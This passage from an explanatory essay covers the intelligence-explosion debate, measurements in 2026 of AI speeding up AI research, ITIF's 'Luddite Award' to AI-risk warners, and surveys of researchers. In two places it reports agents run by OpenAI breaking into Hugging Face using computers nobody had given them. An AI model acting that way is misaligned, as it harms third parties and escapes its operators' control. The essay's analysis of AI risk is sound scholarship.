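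The model measures progress in rounds, so the time people have to respond depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, even r = 1.2 needs 20 years to multiply ability by about 20. If every round takes two weeks, the same growth takes 40 weeks. Rounds might also get shorter. Suppose r = 1.0, the first round takes a year, and each round takes 20% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into five years. No real system could do that, since training and testing always take some time, but the example shows that even if gains per round are steady, they could arrive faster and faster.

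Walsh cautions that the value of r depends on how one measures intelligence, and there is no agreed measure. Exponential growth on one scale becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in November 2017. Yudkowsky answered the following month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes the essay at length.

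Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, an environment and a civilisation's tools as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little. If raw brainpower gave people control over the world, those with exceptional IQs would have it, and they do not. He also argued that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that it has been improving its own tools for a very long time without an intelligence explosion. Whenever one part of such a system speeds up, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He denied only that this typically leads to an explosion, a more moderate claim than his essay's title.

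One of his supporting arguments was bad. He claimed that general intelligence cannot exist because, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem concerns random problems and has no useful implications for the limits of AI. As Yudkowsky explained, the real world is full of regularities, and a method that can learn many kinds of them will do well on many of the problems that come up.

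Yudkowsky also rejected the inference from people with high IQs. Human brains all have nearly the same size and design, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what a very different brain could do. The smartest chimpanzee would be a poor guide to whether humans could reach the Moon. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started without any human games and surpassed the best human play within three days. This refutes the idea that a machine must stay close to the human range, but Go is an unusually favourable case. A program can play millions of games against itself, so it doesn't have to meet Dietterich's first requirement, running experiments on the world.

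Yudkowsky and Chollet were closer on bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but physical experiments ran no faster, progress might speed up by only 50 times. Chollet held that "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." They disagreed about how much the other parts of the process would limit the speed-up.

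*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a bottleneck can work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 10 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and the gain can never exceed 2. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

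Yudkowsky's best counterexample to Chollet was world GDP, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. But people achieved that growth partly by putting in more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling across a range of industries and that additional researchers made up the difference. An AI that could do research might supply the extra researchers itself, which no earlier technology could do.

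### Danger without an explosion

Even if Walsh and Chollet were right that no intelligence explosion is coming, Bostrom's argument about misaligned goals would still apply to machines with more than human intelligence, however they arrive. Walsh himself expected such machines by about the middle of the century. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he now saw self-improvement as only one part of a wider question about how an AI system's power grows with more resources and further work. Go programs, for example, had improved very fast without redesigning themselves.

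He also answered the argument that intelligence has limits, pointing out that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a flame-proof suit will not save anyone near it. A limit on intelligence is reassuring only if it lies close to human ability, and neither Walsh nor Chollet showed that it does.

Their objections do matter in judging how much danger there is, because the repeated correction that Pinker and LeCun relied on is most likely to work if progress is slow.

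### How fast was the loop running in 2026?

By 2026 AI companies were using AI to build AI, and most of the published numbers came from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. It also reported that Claude's best speed-up of AI training code had risen from threefold in mid-2025 to 52-fold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*. OpenAI began calling its agents "automated research interns" that summer. It reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the company's own test of how well AI can help to improve AI, against 41.7% for the previous model. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer, points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of questions or the weights behind the score. All these figures describe AI's contribution to the work, not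 how much faster the models improve as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that in September 2026. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The reasoning runs as follows:

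- Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
- Across past models, 1% more efficiency goes with about 0.065 more ECI points.
- One extra point therefore leads to at least one further point only if it raises research effort by about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1.

They estimated the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed the effect was about zero in February 2025, so over the 16 ECI points gained since then, productivity rose 9% per point. On this estimate, each point produces about 0.6 of another (r = 0.6 in the model above), so the loop does not sustain itself. One point gained by other means would still become about two and a half points in total.

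Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the answer depends on the input they know least about. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. They also think the effect per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest step. The engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over the same 16 points.

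The first detailed outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with much uncertainty.

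Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. METR also warned that the index, which covers tasks with easily verified answers, may exaggerate the real improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports complaints about a lack of rigour, along with the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

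Even if the loop cannot sustain itself, AI assistants could double the pace of research once before it levels off. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make six years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, in three years. If it doubles again in each of the next two years, Anthropic will make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. One measured doubling is not enough to tell which will happen. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took the more alarming possibility seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

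### How the old objections have fared

The claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI has held up worst. If METR is right, adding machine labour sped up Anthropic's research considerably, so a shortage of skilled work had been holding it back. Chollet's wider point about bottlenecks has held up much better. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing. But even if the staff overestimated their speed-up several times over, much of it did not carry over to the company as a whole.

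Walsh's argument about learning to learn still has some force, but it is weaker than it was in 2016 because AI systems now contribute to the methods that produce their successors. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Huxiu describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, which also did better on tasks it had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at making further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, finds such gains in limited settings but no reliably accelerating self-improvement.

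Walsh was probably right that human-level ability is not a special tipping point. The speed-up at Anthropic began with AI assistants that could not do the most important work alone. This is not reassuring, because it means acceleration can start before anyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived.

It is still unclear whether diminishing returns will slow AI's improvement of itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed for experiments. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Brooks's warning that exponential trends end when an input runs out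 still applies.

Dietterich wrote in 2015 that developers used almost no AI systems to design new algorithms, which is no longer true. He proposed limiting the resources such systems receive. That is still possible, but companies have been giving them more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. Limits are also harder to enforce than he expected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were using computers nobody had given them.

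## Why did a Washington think tank give a Luddite Award to people who warned about AI?

Ng, Brooks, LeCun and Walsh argued about what machines would be able or inclined to do. ITIF, a think tank that promotes policies favourable to new technology, was more concerned with the effect of the warnings. Its founder and president, Robert Atkinson, thought talk of an AI catastrophe would frighten politicians and the public into withdrawing support from AI research. That claim doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, and it can be partly tested against what happened in the following years.

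### The panel of June 2015

On 30 June 2015 ITIF held a public discussion in Washington. Its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), set the fears of Musk and Gates against the view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense". Atkinson sat on the panel with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech.

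CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) quoted Russell comparing AI research to a drive towards a cliff. If researchers succeeded, he said, they would take humanity over the edge, and they "kind of hope we'll run out of gas" first. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he also compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, and spoke of a tipping point after which the damage is irreversible. Soares did not want anyone to stop AI research, but he complained that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, and very little time into making them conform with human goals. InsideSources quoted him calling even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity "a huge frickin' deal".

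Veloso had the strongest doubts about the technology. She said that robots that play football very well in 2050 won't be able to do anything else, such as scramble eggs or find their way down a corridor. She did not foresee anyone combining language, planning and the other abilities in one system. (Language models have since combined many of them, though robots lag far behind.) She compared the dangers of AI to those of texting, since governments can regulate texting by drivers without removing the function from phones. She still wanted research on safety. Krakovna (2015) disclosed in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* that Veloso, like Russell, held a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Arkin did not trust researchers to handle the matter alone. He suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their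 work.

Atkinson said the country should double or even triple its AI research. He also supported funding safety measures, but he objected to discussing AI "in these apocalyptic terms" and rebuked the other panellists for telling policymakers and the media that "we could all die". He accused some of them of Luddism, although none had argued against AI research.

According to ITIF's account of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, the speakers' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally favoured research to make machines perform as designed and avoid unintended consequences. Atkinson agreed that this work should already be happening. He objected to how people talked about the danger, but it is hard to persuade funders that safety research deserves money without describing what could go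 wrong.

### Two nominations in December

In January 2015 ITIF (2015) announced its first annual Luddite Awards, for those who had done the most "to smash the engines of innovation". The awards are named after Ned Ludd, the supposed leader of the English workers who destroyed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. The first winners were four American states that had stopped Musk's company, Tesla, from opening its own shops, according to Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015). Musk himself was nominated the next year.

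ITIF published ten new nominees on 21 December 2015 and opened an online poll. In the introduction to its nominee report, ITIF (2015) described "neo-Luddites" as economic and ideological interests that fight innovation with "bad ideas" instead of sledgehammers. Six of the ten entries concerned governments or regulators. Ohio and other states had banned red-light cameras, for example, and California's governor had vetoed radio chips in driving licences. The two entries about AI concerned people who had only argued for something:

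- "Alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, among whom ITIF named Musk, Hawking and Gates.
- Advocates of a ban on "killer robots", among whom it named Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

In *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, Price (2015) quoted Atkinson's reasoning for the first of these entries. Atkinson wrote that fully autonomous systems, if they ever came, were "more like a century than a decade" away, that this "should not be debatable", and that worry about "Skynet" becoming self-aware was therefore premature. His own panel had debated the timing six months earlier, and their estimates differed by a factor of thirty. Hawking, one of the people Atkinson was criticising, had given a similar timescale in May, when he said that AI could outpace humans within the next 100 years.

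Atkinson summarised Bostrom as arguing that superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". Bostrom's paperclip machine does not seek either.

The "killer robots" entry was partly a response to a July 2015 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reports that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, Hawking, Chomsky and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted a ban on weapons that "engage targets without human intervention", as quoted by IBTimes UK. Human Rights Watch also campaigned for a pre-emptive ban, ahead of a treaty conference in Geneva in December 2016.

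ITIF replied that robots would make armies more capable and keep soldiers out of danger. It said the robots might also spare civilians, if programmers could make them attack only known enemy combatants. Gizmodo, which quoted this argument, doubted that a machine could tell combatants from civilians and expected any enemy to build such weapons too.

The dispute over autonomous weapons was separate from the one about long-term AI risk. A weapon that picks its own targets needs only narrow AI, and people would be using it to kill on purpose. Someone could support a ban on such weapons and still doubt Bostrom's scenario. Toby Walsh, for example, campaigned for a ban but argued against an intelligence explosion. The press often missed the distinction. ITIF had listed the weapons campaign as a separate entry, which lost, but Bolton counted the signatories of the weapons letter among the winners,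 and Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, took the award as a reference to that letter.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Three days after the nominations, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, published a reply on the institute's website, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They divided ITIF's case into three points and answered each.

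Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the year's two open letters, they wrote, and the aim was to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial. The computing pioneer Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could cause problems. If these two, Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they argued, "then the word has lost its meaning". The names show that the label was a bad fit, but not that the worry was correct, since someone as accomplished as Musk can still be wrong about AI.

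**Autonomous weapons.** Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both fields continued to flourish, and President Nixon held that giving up biological weapons would not harm American security. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that a ban would damage AI research, but it is less helpful on whether governments could enforce one, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether its software chooses its own targets.

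ITIF had called research on long-term safety unnecessary and a threat to funding. Russell and Tegmark objected that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that researchers' estimates in recent surveys ranged from "not very far off" to never. They argued for starting early, as Russell later did with his asteroid analogy. In reply to the claim about funding, they wrote that without safety research, a local failure such as the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading played a part, could damage public confidence and slow the whole field.

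They went further and said that Atkinson appeared to want researchers to hide risks rather than endanger their grants. That was harsher than his stated position, since he had backed safety research on the panel and the following June called for "open and frank discussion" of AI's challenges. But calling people Luddites for describing a risk does not make frank discussion easier.

### The vote

On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27% of the vote, against nine other candidates. It did not say how many people voted. The result is no guide to public opinion, because the voters were self-selected and ITIF asked them which idea was worst, not whether AI was dangerous.

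"Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking, and he called them pioneers of science and technology. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research. They received the prize because, in his view, they had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood by demonising AI.

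Few commentators liked the award. VentureBeat's *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite* took Musk's nomination as a sign of how extreme American faith in technology had become. Patel agreed with ITIF that such letters feed public fear when nobody is close to building Skynet, but thought that calling people Luddites hindered a worthwhile discussion.

Perelman (2016) attacked the practice of giving such awards in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the blog of *Ubiquity*, a magazine published by the Association for Computing Machinery. He compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-supported research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought the fear of ridicule had discouraged the risk-taking that discovery needs. ITIF, which Perelman described as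 mostly funded by a handful of technology companies, had adopted a kind of award with a record of hurting the cause it was supposed to serve.

Perelman shared ITIF's impatience with baseless fears about vaccines and genetically modified food. He thought the honest way to answer a mistaken fear was to point out the mistake. He also asked whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, were "all mere Luddites". His examples count against the idea that anyone who wants to limit a technology opposes progress, but they don't show whether AI resembles either case.

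### Did alarm cost AI research money?

Atkinson's argument against the warnings was a chain of cause and effect:

1. Famous people describe AI as a threat to human survival.
2. The public and policymakers take fright.
3. They give less support to the research, development and adoption of AI.
4. Productivity, jobs and wages grow more slowly, and people miss out on benefits such as better medical diagnosis.

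In the nominee report, he explained how fear of AI would reduce research funding. He wrote that no legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race", and that continuing the campaign "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money for controlling AI.

Spending between 2014 and 2017 does not fit the third step. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) wrote that major corporations had invested billions of dollars in AI and robotics in 2014, the year the warnings began to attract attention, and expected dramatically more. In December 2015, the month of the nominations, Musk and others announced OpenAI with a commitment of $1 billion. Russell and Tegmark called this arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history and said the field was enjoying more investment than ever. Private investment kept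 rising through 2017. Policymakers in Washington showed no obvious alarm either. In October 2016, the NSTC, the White House council that coordinates federal science policy, published a report on AI, accompanied by a plan for federally funded AI research.

The $1 billion for OpenAI had been committed but not yet spent. Russell and Tegmark also mentioned $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation, but those sums were for the kind of research that Atkinson had expected to survive.

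Rising investment also does not show that the warnings did no harm to funding. Suppose that spending tripled from 100 to 300 over three years, but would have reached 330 if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings would then have reduced spending by 30, and the totals would not reveal the loss. The record refutes the prediction that funding would dry up, but it cannot rule out a smaller loss, or a gain. A gain is plausible in at least one case. Musk had been warning about AI for more than a year when he helped to start OpenAI, whose stated aim was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Some of the alarm thus led to spending on more capable AI, an outcome that neither Atkinson nor MIRI had been hoping for.

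AI research had lost funding before, but for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell (2017) describe two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another about a decade later, when investment slowed. They blame people who overstated the progress of the research and then could not deliver. If that history is a guide, Atkinson's promises that AI was "going to cure diseases" and alleviate poverty also put funding at risk.

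The best precedent for his chain is Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops. In a later ITIF report, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) point out that many European countries banned these crops out of fear, although scientists almost unanimously consider them safe. Fear can clearly hold a technology back. But those governments overruled the scientists, whereas some of the people warning about AI were leading AI scientists.

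### The report of June 2016

Five months after the award, Atkinson (2016) set out his full case in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*. He blamed AI's bad reputation on critics "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" and on media seeking clicks, and he responded to five claims.

| Claim that Atkinson calls a myth | His answer |
|---|---|
| AI will destroy most jobs | It will raise productivity modestly and have no effect on the overall number of jobs |
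| AI will make people stupid | It will help them to make smarter decisions |
| AI will destroy privacy | Laws already govern the use of data, whether or not AI analyses it |
| AI will enable bias and abuse | In most cases it will be less biased than people |
| AI will exterminate humanity | People will be lucky if machines become able to make them a sandwich |

Ng had complained that talk of evil robots drew attention away from job losses, but Atkinson dismissed the fear of job losses as well as the fear of extinction. On present-day harms, he at least argued about the evidence. For example, he proposed judging bias by comparing a system's errors with those of the people it replaces. This is a sensible test, but a system can do worse than those people.

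His answer on extinction had two parts, and the first was that human-level machines were unlikely ever to exist. Computer chips were improving more slowly, he wrote, and "progress in AI outside of deep learning is relatively modest". The exception proved more important, because deep learning produced the language models of the 2020s. He also quoted Brooks on the habit of inferring competence from performance, and thanked him and five others for input to the report. But Brooks had limited his remark to the machines "of today and of the next few decades", so it doesn't support a claim about what people will ever build.

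Second, Atkinson argued that human-level machines would stay under control even if someone did build them, "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He added that people treat all technologies in the marketplace this way. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors", tools that serve humans.

Tractors are an awkward example because they killed farmers by overturning for decades, until manufacturers began to fit protective frames as standard. The companies that sold ozone-destroying chemicals thought they were exceptionally safe, but were wrong about their effects high in the atmosphere. Builders may want a safe product, but they can only refuse to build an unsafe one if they know it is unsafe. They may also sell a product whose harm falls on other people. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had built and was running broke into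 Hugging Face, though OpenAI did not intend them to.

The comparison with a shovel also fits some AI systems better than others. A shovel does nothing until someone pushes it, and a 2016 spam filter was not much more independent. The systems that worried Bostrom would choose their own steps towards a goal, as the agents that companies now sell already do within limits.

At the end of the report, Atkinson asked governments for significantly more AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". The signatories of the January 2015 letter had made a very similar request. The request is also hard to reconcile with his confidence that the market would never produce unsafe machines. If he were right about that, governments would have less reason to spend public money on preventing them.

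### The innovation principle

The report's main recommendation was that governments should assume that AI will be fundamentally good, and address its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". Atkinson called this the innovation principle. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a possibly harmful technology until those who propose it show that it is safe.

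Castro and McLaughlin stated the rule more carefully in 2019. They allowed regulation where markets, courts and existing law would not be enough and the potential harm was more than minor. They wrote that it is "completely legitimate" to regulate self-driving cars for safety, but not to hold them back to save jobs. Their examples of excess include a taxi trade group that wanted New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years, and San Francisco's rules for delivery robots, which required more than $1,000 in fees to license one robot and limited permits to 180 days.

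Waiting for problems to appear makes sense with delivery robots. If they start bumping into pedestrians, the city will hear about it and can change the rules. Waiting works less well when nobody can repair the harm afterwards. Suppose a hypothetical precaution costs 5 units and would completely prevent a harm. The expected loss from waiting is the chance of the harm, times its size, times the share that can't be repaired later.

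| Kind of harm | Chance | Size | Share that is permanent | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, small, mostly repairable | 50% | 20 | 10% | 1 | Wait |
| Unlikely, large, mostly repairable | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | Wait |
| Unlikely, large, permanent | 1% | 1,000 | 100% | 10 | Take the precaution |
| Very unlikely, large, permanent | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 1 | Wait |

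*Illustrative values, with a precaution that costs 5.*

ITIF's rule works well for repairable harms, even likely ones. For a large permanent harm, the result depends on the probability, and the break-even point here is 0.5%. If the harm were a hundred times larger, as extinction might be, the break-even point would fall to 0.005%. Soares was making roughly this point with his five percent figure.

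Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". They base the innovation principle on the claim that most innovations pose "modest and not irreversible risks". They therefore need a reason to group advanced AI with most innovations rather than with nuclear power, and they offer two quotations. The head of a robotics company said that an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet as someone was to build the space station from Lego by accident. The AI researcher Pedro Domingos said that the "Terminator scenario", with a sentient AI and a robot army, had no chance of happening. Neither man addressed a machine that does harm without sentience or an army. The comparison to an accident is also misleading, because several companies were trying to build human-level AI.

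In one respect, Perelman's example of the ozone layer supports ITIF's position better than his own. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They dealt with the risk once it had arisen, and the ozone layer is recovering, although it will take decades more. This approach worked because the damage built up slowly, scientists could measure it, and most of it was reversible. Bostrom's argument is about a risk that might meet none of these conditions.

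The burden of a precaution matters as much as the harm it is meant to prevent. Research is cheap and delays nothing, and ITIF supported it. Regulation in 2016 would have been much harder to justify, for the reason Brooks later gave in reply to Musk, so Atkinson's rule is a stronger objection to Musk than to the researchers who signed the January letter.

### Other policy groups

Thierer and colleagues made an argument similar to ITIF's in their 2017 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They recommended "permissionless innovation", meaning that governments should allow experiments by default and that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". They made an exception where someone could present a compelling case that an invention would seriously harm society.

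The rules they most wanted to prevent had little to do with extinction. They reported that when the White House asked for public comments on AI in 2016, the most restrictive proposals came from people worried about discrimination by algorithms. They also expected most AI of the next few decades to stay "weak and highly specialized", but general-purpose chatbots reached the public five years later.

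ITIF's reasoning was common among groups that favoured light regulation, but holding a public vote to give named scientists a booby prize was unusual. Thierer had been writing about "technopanics" since 2013, three years before Atkinson warned of an AI "techno-panic". He was still using the word in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, in which Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) catalogued what they considered the extreme rhetoric of 2023 and 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank best known for its work on security, has also urged "a high degree of skepticism" about an AI takeover, in *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*.

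### ITIF after 2016

ITIF continued to take its case to governments. In December 2017 its vice president, Daniel Castro, testified to a Senate subcommittee on how to govern AI (Castro (2017), in *Digital Decision-Making*). The following month ITIF cited the report on the five myths in evidence to a California state commission. Later in 2018 it urged the G7 countries to base any rules for new production technologies on the innovation principle.

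In their 2019 report, Castro and McLaughlin criticized Musk as harshly as ITIF had when it gave the award. They called him "completely wrong" and found it troubling that some people took him seriously. They also made two new arguments against a ban on autonomous weapons, that defence agencies had historically paid for much American research and that the software for a driverless tank would be useful in civilian vehicles. In the accompanying press release, ITIF (2019) recommended that governments instead take steps such as holding those who use algorithms accountable for them, helping workers to change jobs, and setting the same performance standards for AI as for people.

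Atkinson has continued to expect gradual change. In November 2023, he told a Senate forum on AI and work that "Dystopian Job Predictions Are Wrong" and that any change in the labour market would be manageable (Atkinson, 2023). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) interviewed him about his book on forty technology myths, co-written with David Moschella, another of the people he had thanked in 2016.

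Atkinson's most recent essay on AI, *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* (2026), is about markets rather than catastrophe. After cautioning that nobody can predict the future, he compares AI to the internet after the dot-com boom and expects a few hiccups followed by sustained growth. In 2015, he thought that how far off autonomous machines were should not even be open to debate.

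## Did the sceptics speak for most AI researchers?

Sceptics often wrote as though their whole profession agreed with them. Brooks contrasted Musk with people who actually worked in AI, and Atkinson thought it should not be open to debate that autonomous machines were a long way off. Surveys of AI researchers support the sceptics on timing but not on danger. Most researchers in 2016 and 2017 expected human-level AI to take several decades, but researchers were more divided on whether the problem deserved work yet than either side's headlines suggested.

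### Etzioni's eighty fellows

Etzioni made the most direct claim to speak for the field. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's description of superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them replied, or 41%:

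- In the next 10 years: nobody.
- In 10 to 25 years: 6 people (7.5%).
- In more than 25 years: 54 people (67.5%).
- Never: 20 people (25%).

Eminent researchers answered Etzioni's survey, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks, Ed Feigenbaum and Peter Norvig (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

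The poll is good evidence that leading researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, since 74 of the 80 fellows put it more than 25 years away or ruled it out. It is also evidence that most expected it eventually, since 60 gave some date. But Etzioni did not ask whether they considered it a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000 and welcomed it. Only "never" implies that superintelligence poses no danger, so the number of fellows who saw no threat could be anywhere from 20 to 80.

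The four answer options also gave respondents no way to express uncertainty. Someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably still have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was the most likely answer. But a 30% chance has very different implications for planning than no chance.

### The survey Etzioni was answering

Etzioni had objected to the expert surveys that Bostrom cited in his book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the main one, which collected answers in 2012 and 2013. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31%). They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They also asked people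 to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
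| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

*Results from Müller and Bostrom.*

Etzioni was right to want a different sample. About two thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted. Those at the general-intelligence conferences, who had chosen to work on human-level AI, were the most willing to answer. They also gave the earliest dates for human-level AI and the highest chance of catastrophe. Walsh made the same criticism.

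The most-cited authors' answers are a fairer test, and they fit Etzioni's poll well. These authors saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and only a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Anyone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in his poll. Yet on average they also gave an 8% chance of existential catastrophe. That is much lower than the 18% for the whole sample, and with only 29 people, a few very worried ones could account for much of it, but it is still hard to describe as a belief that there is no threat.

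Some computer scientists had been worried for decades. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll by the British researcher Donald Michie of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

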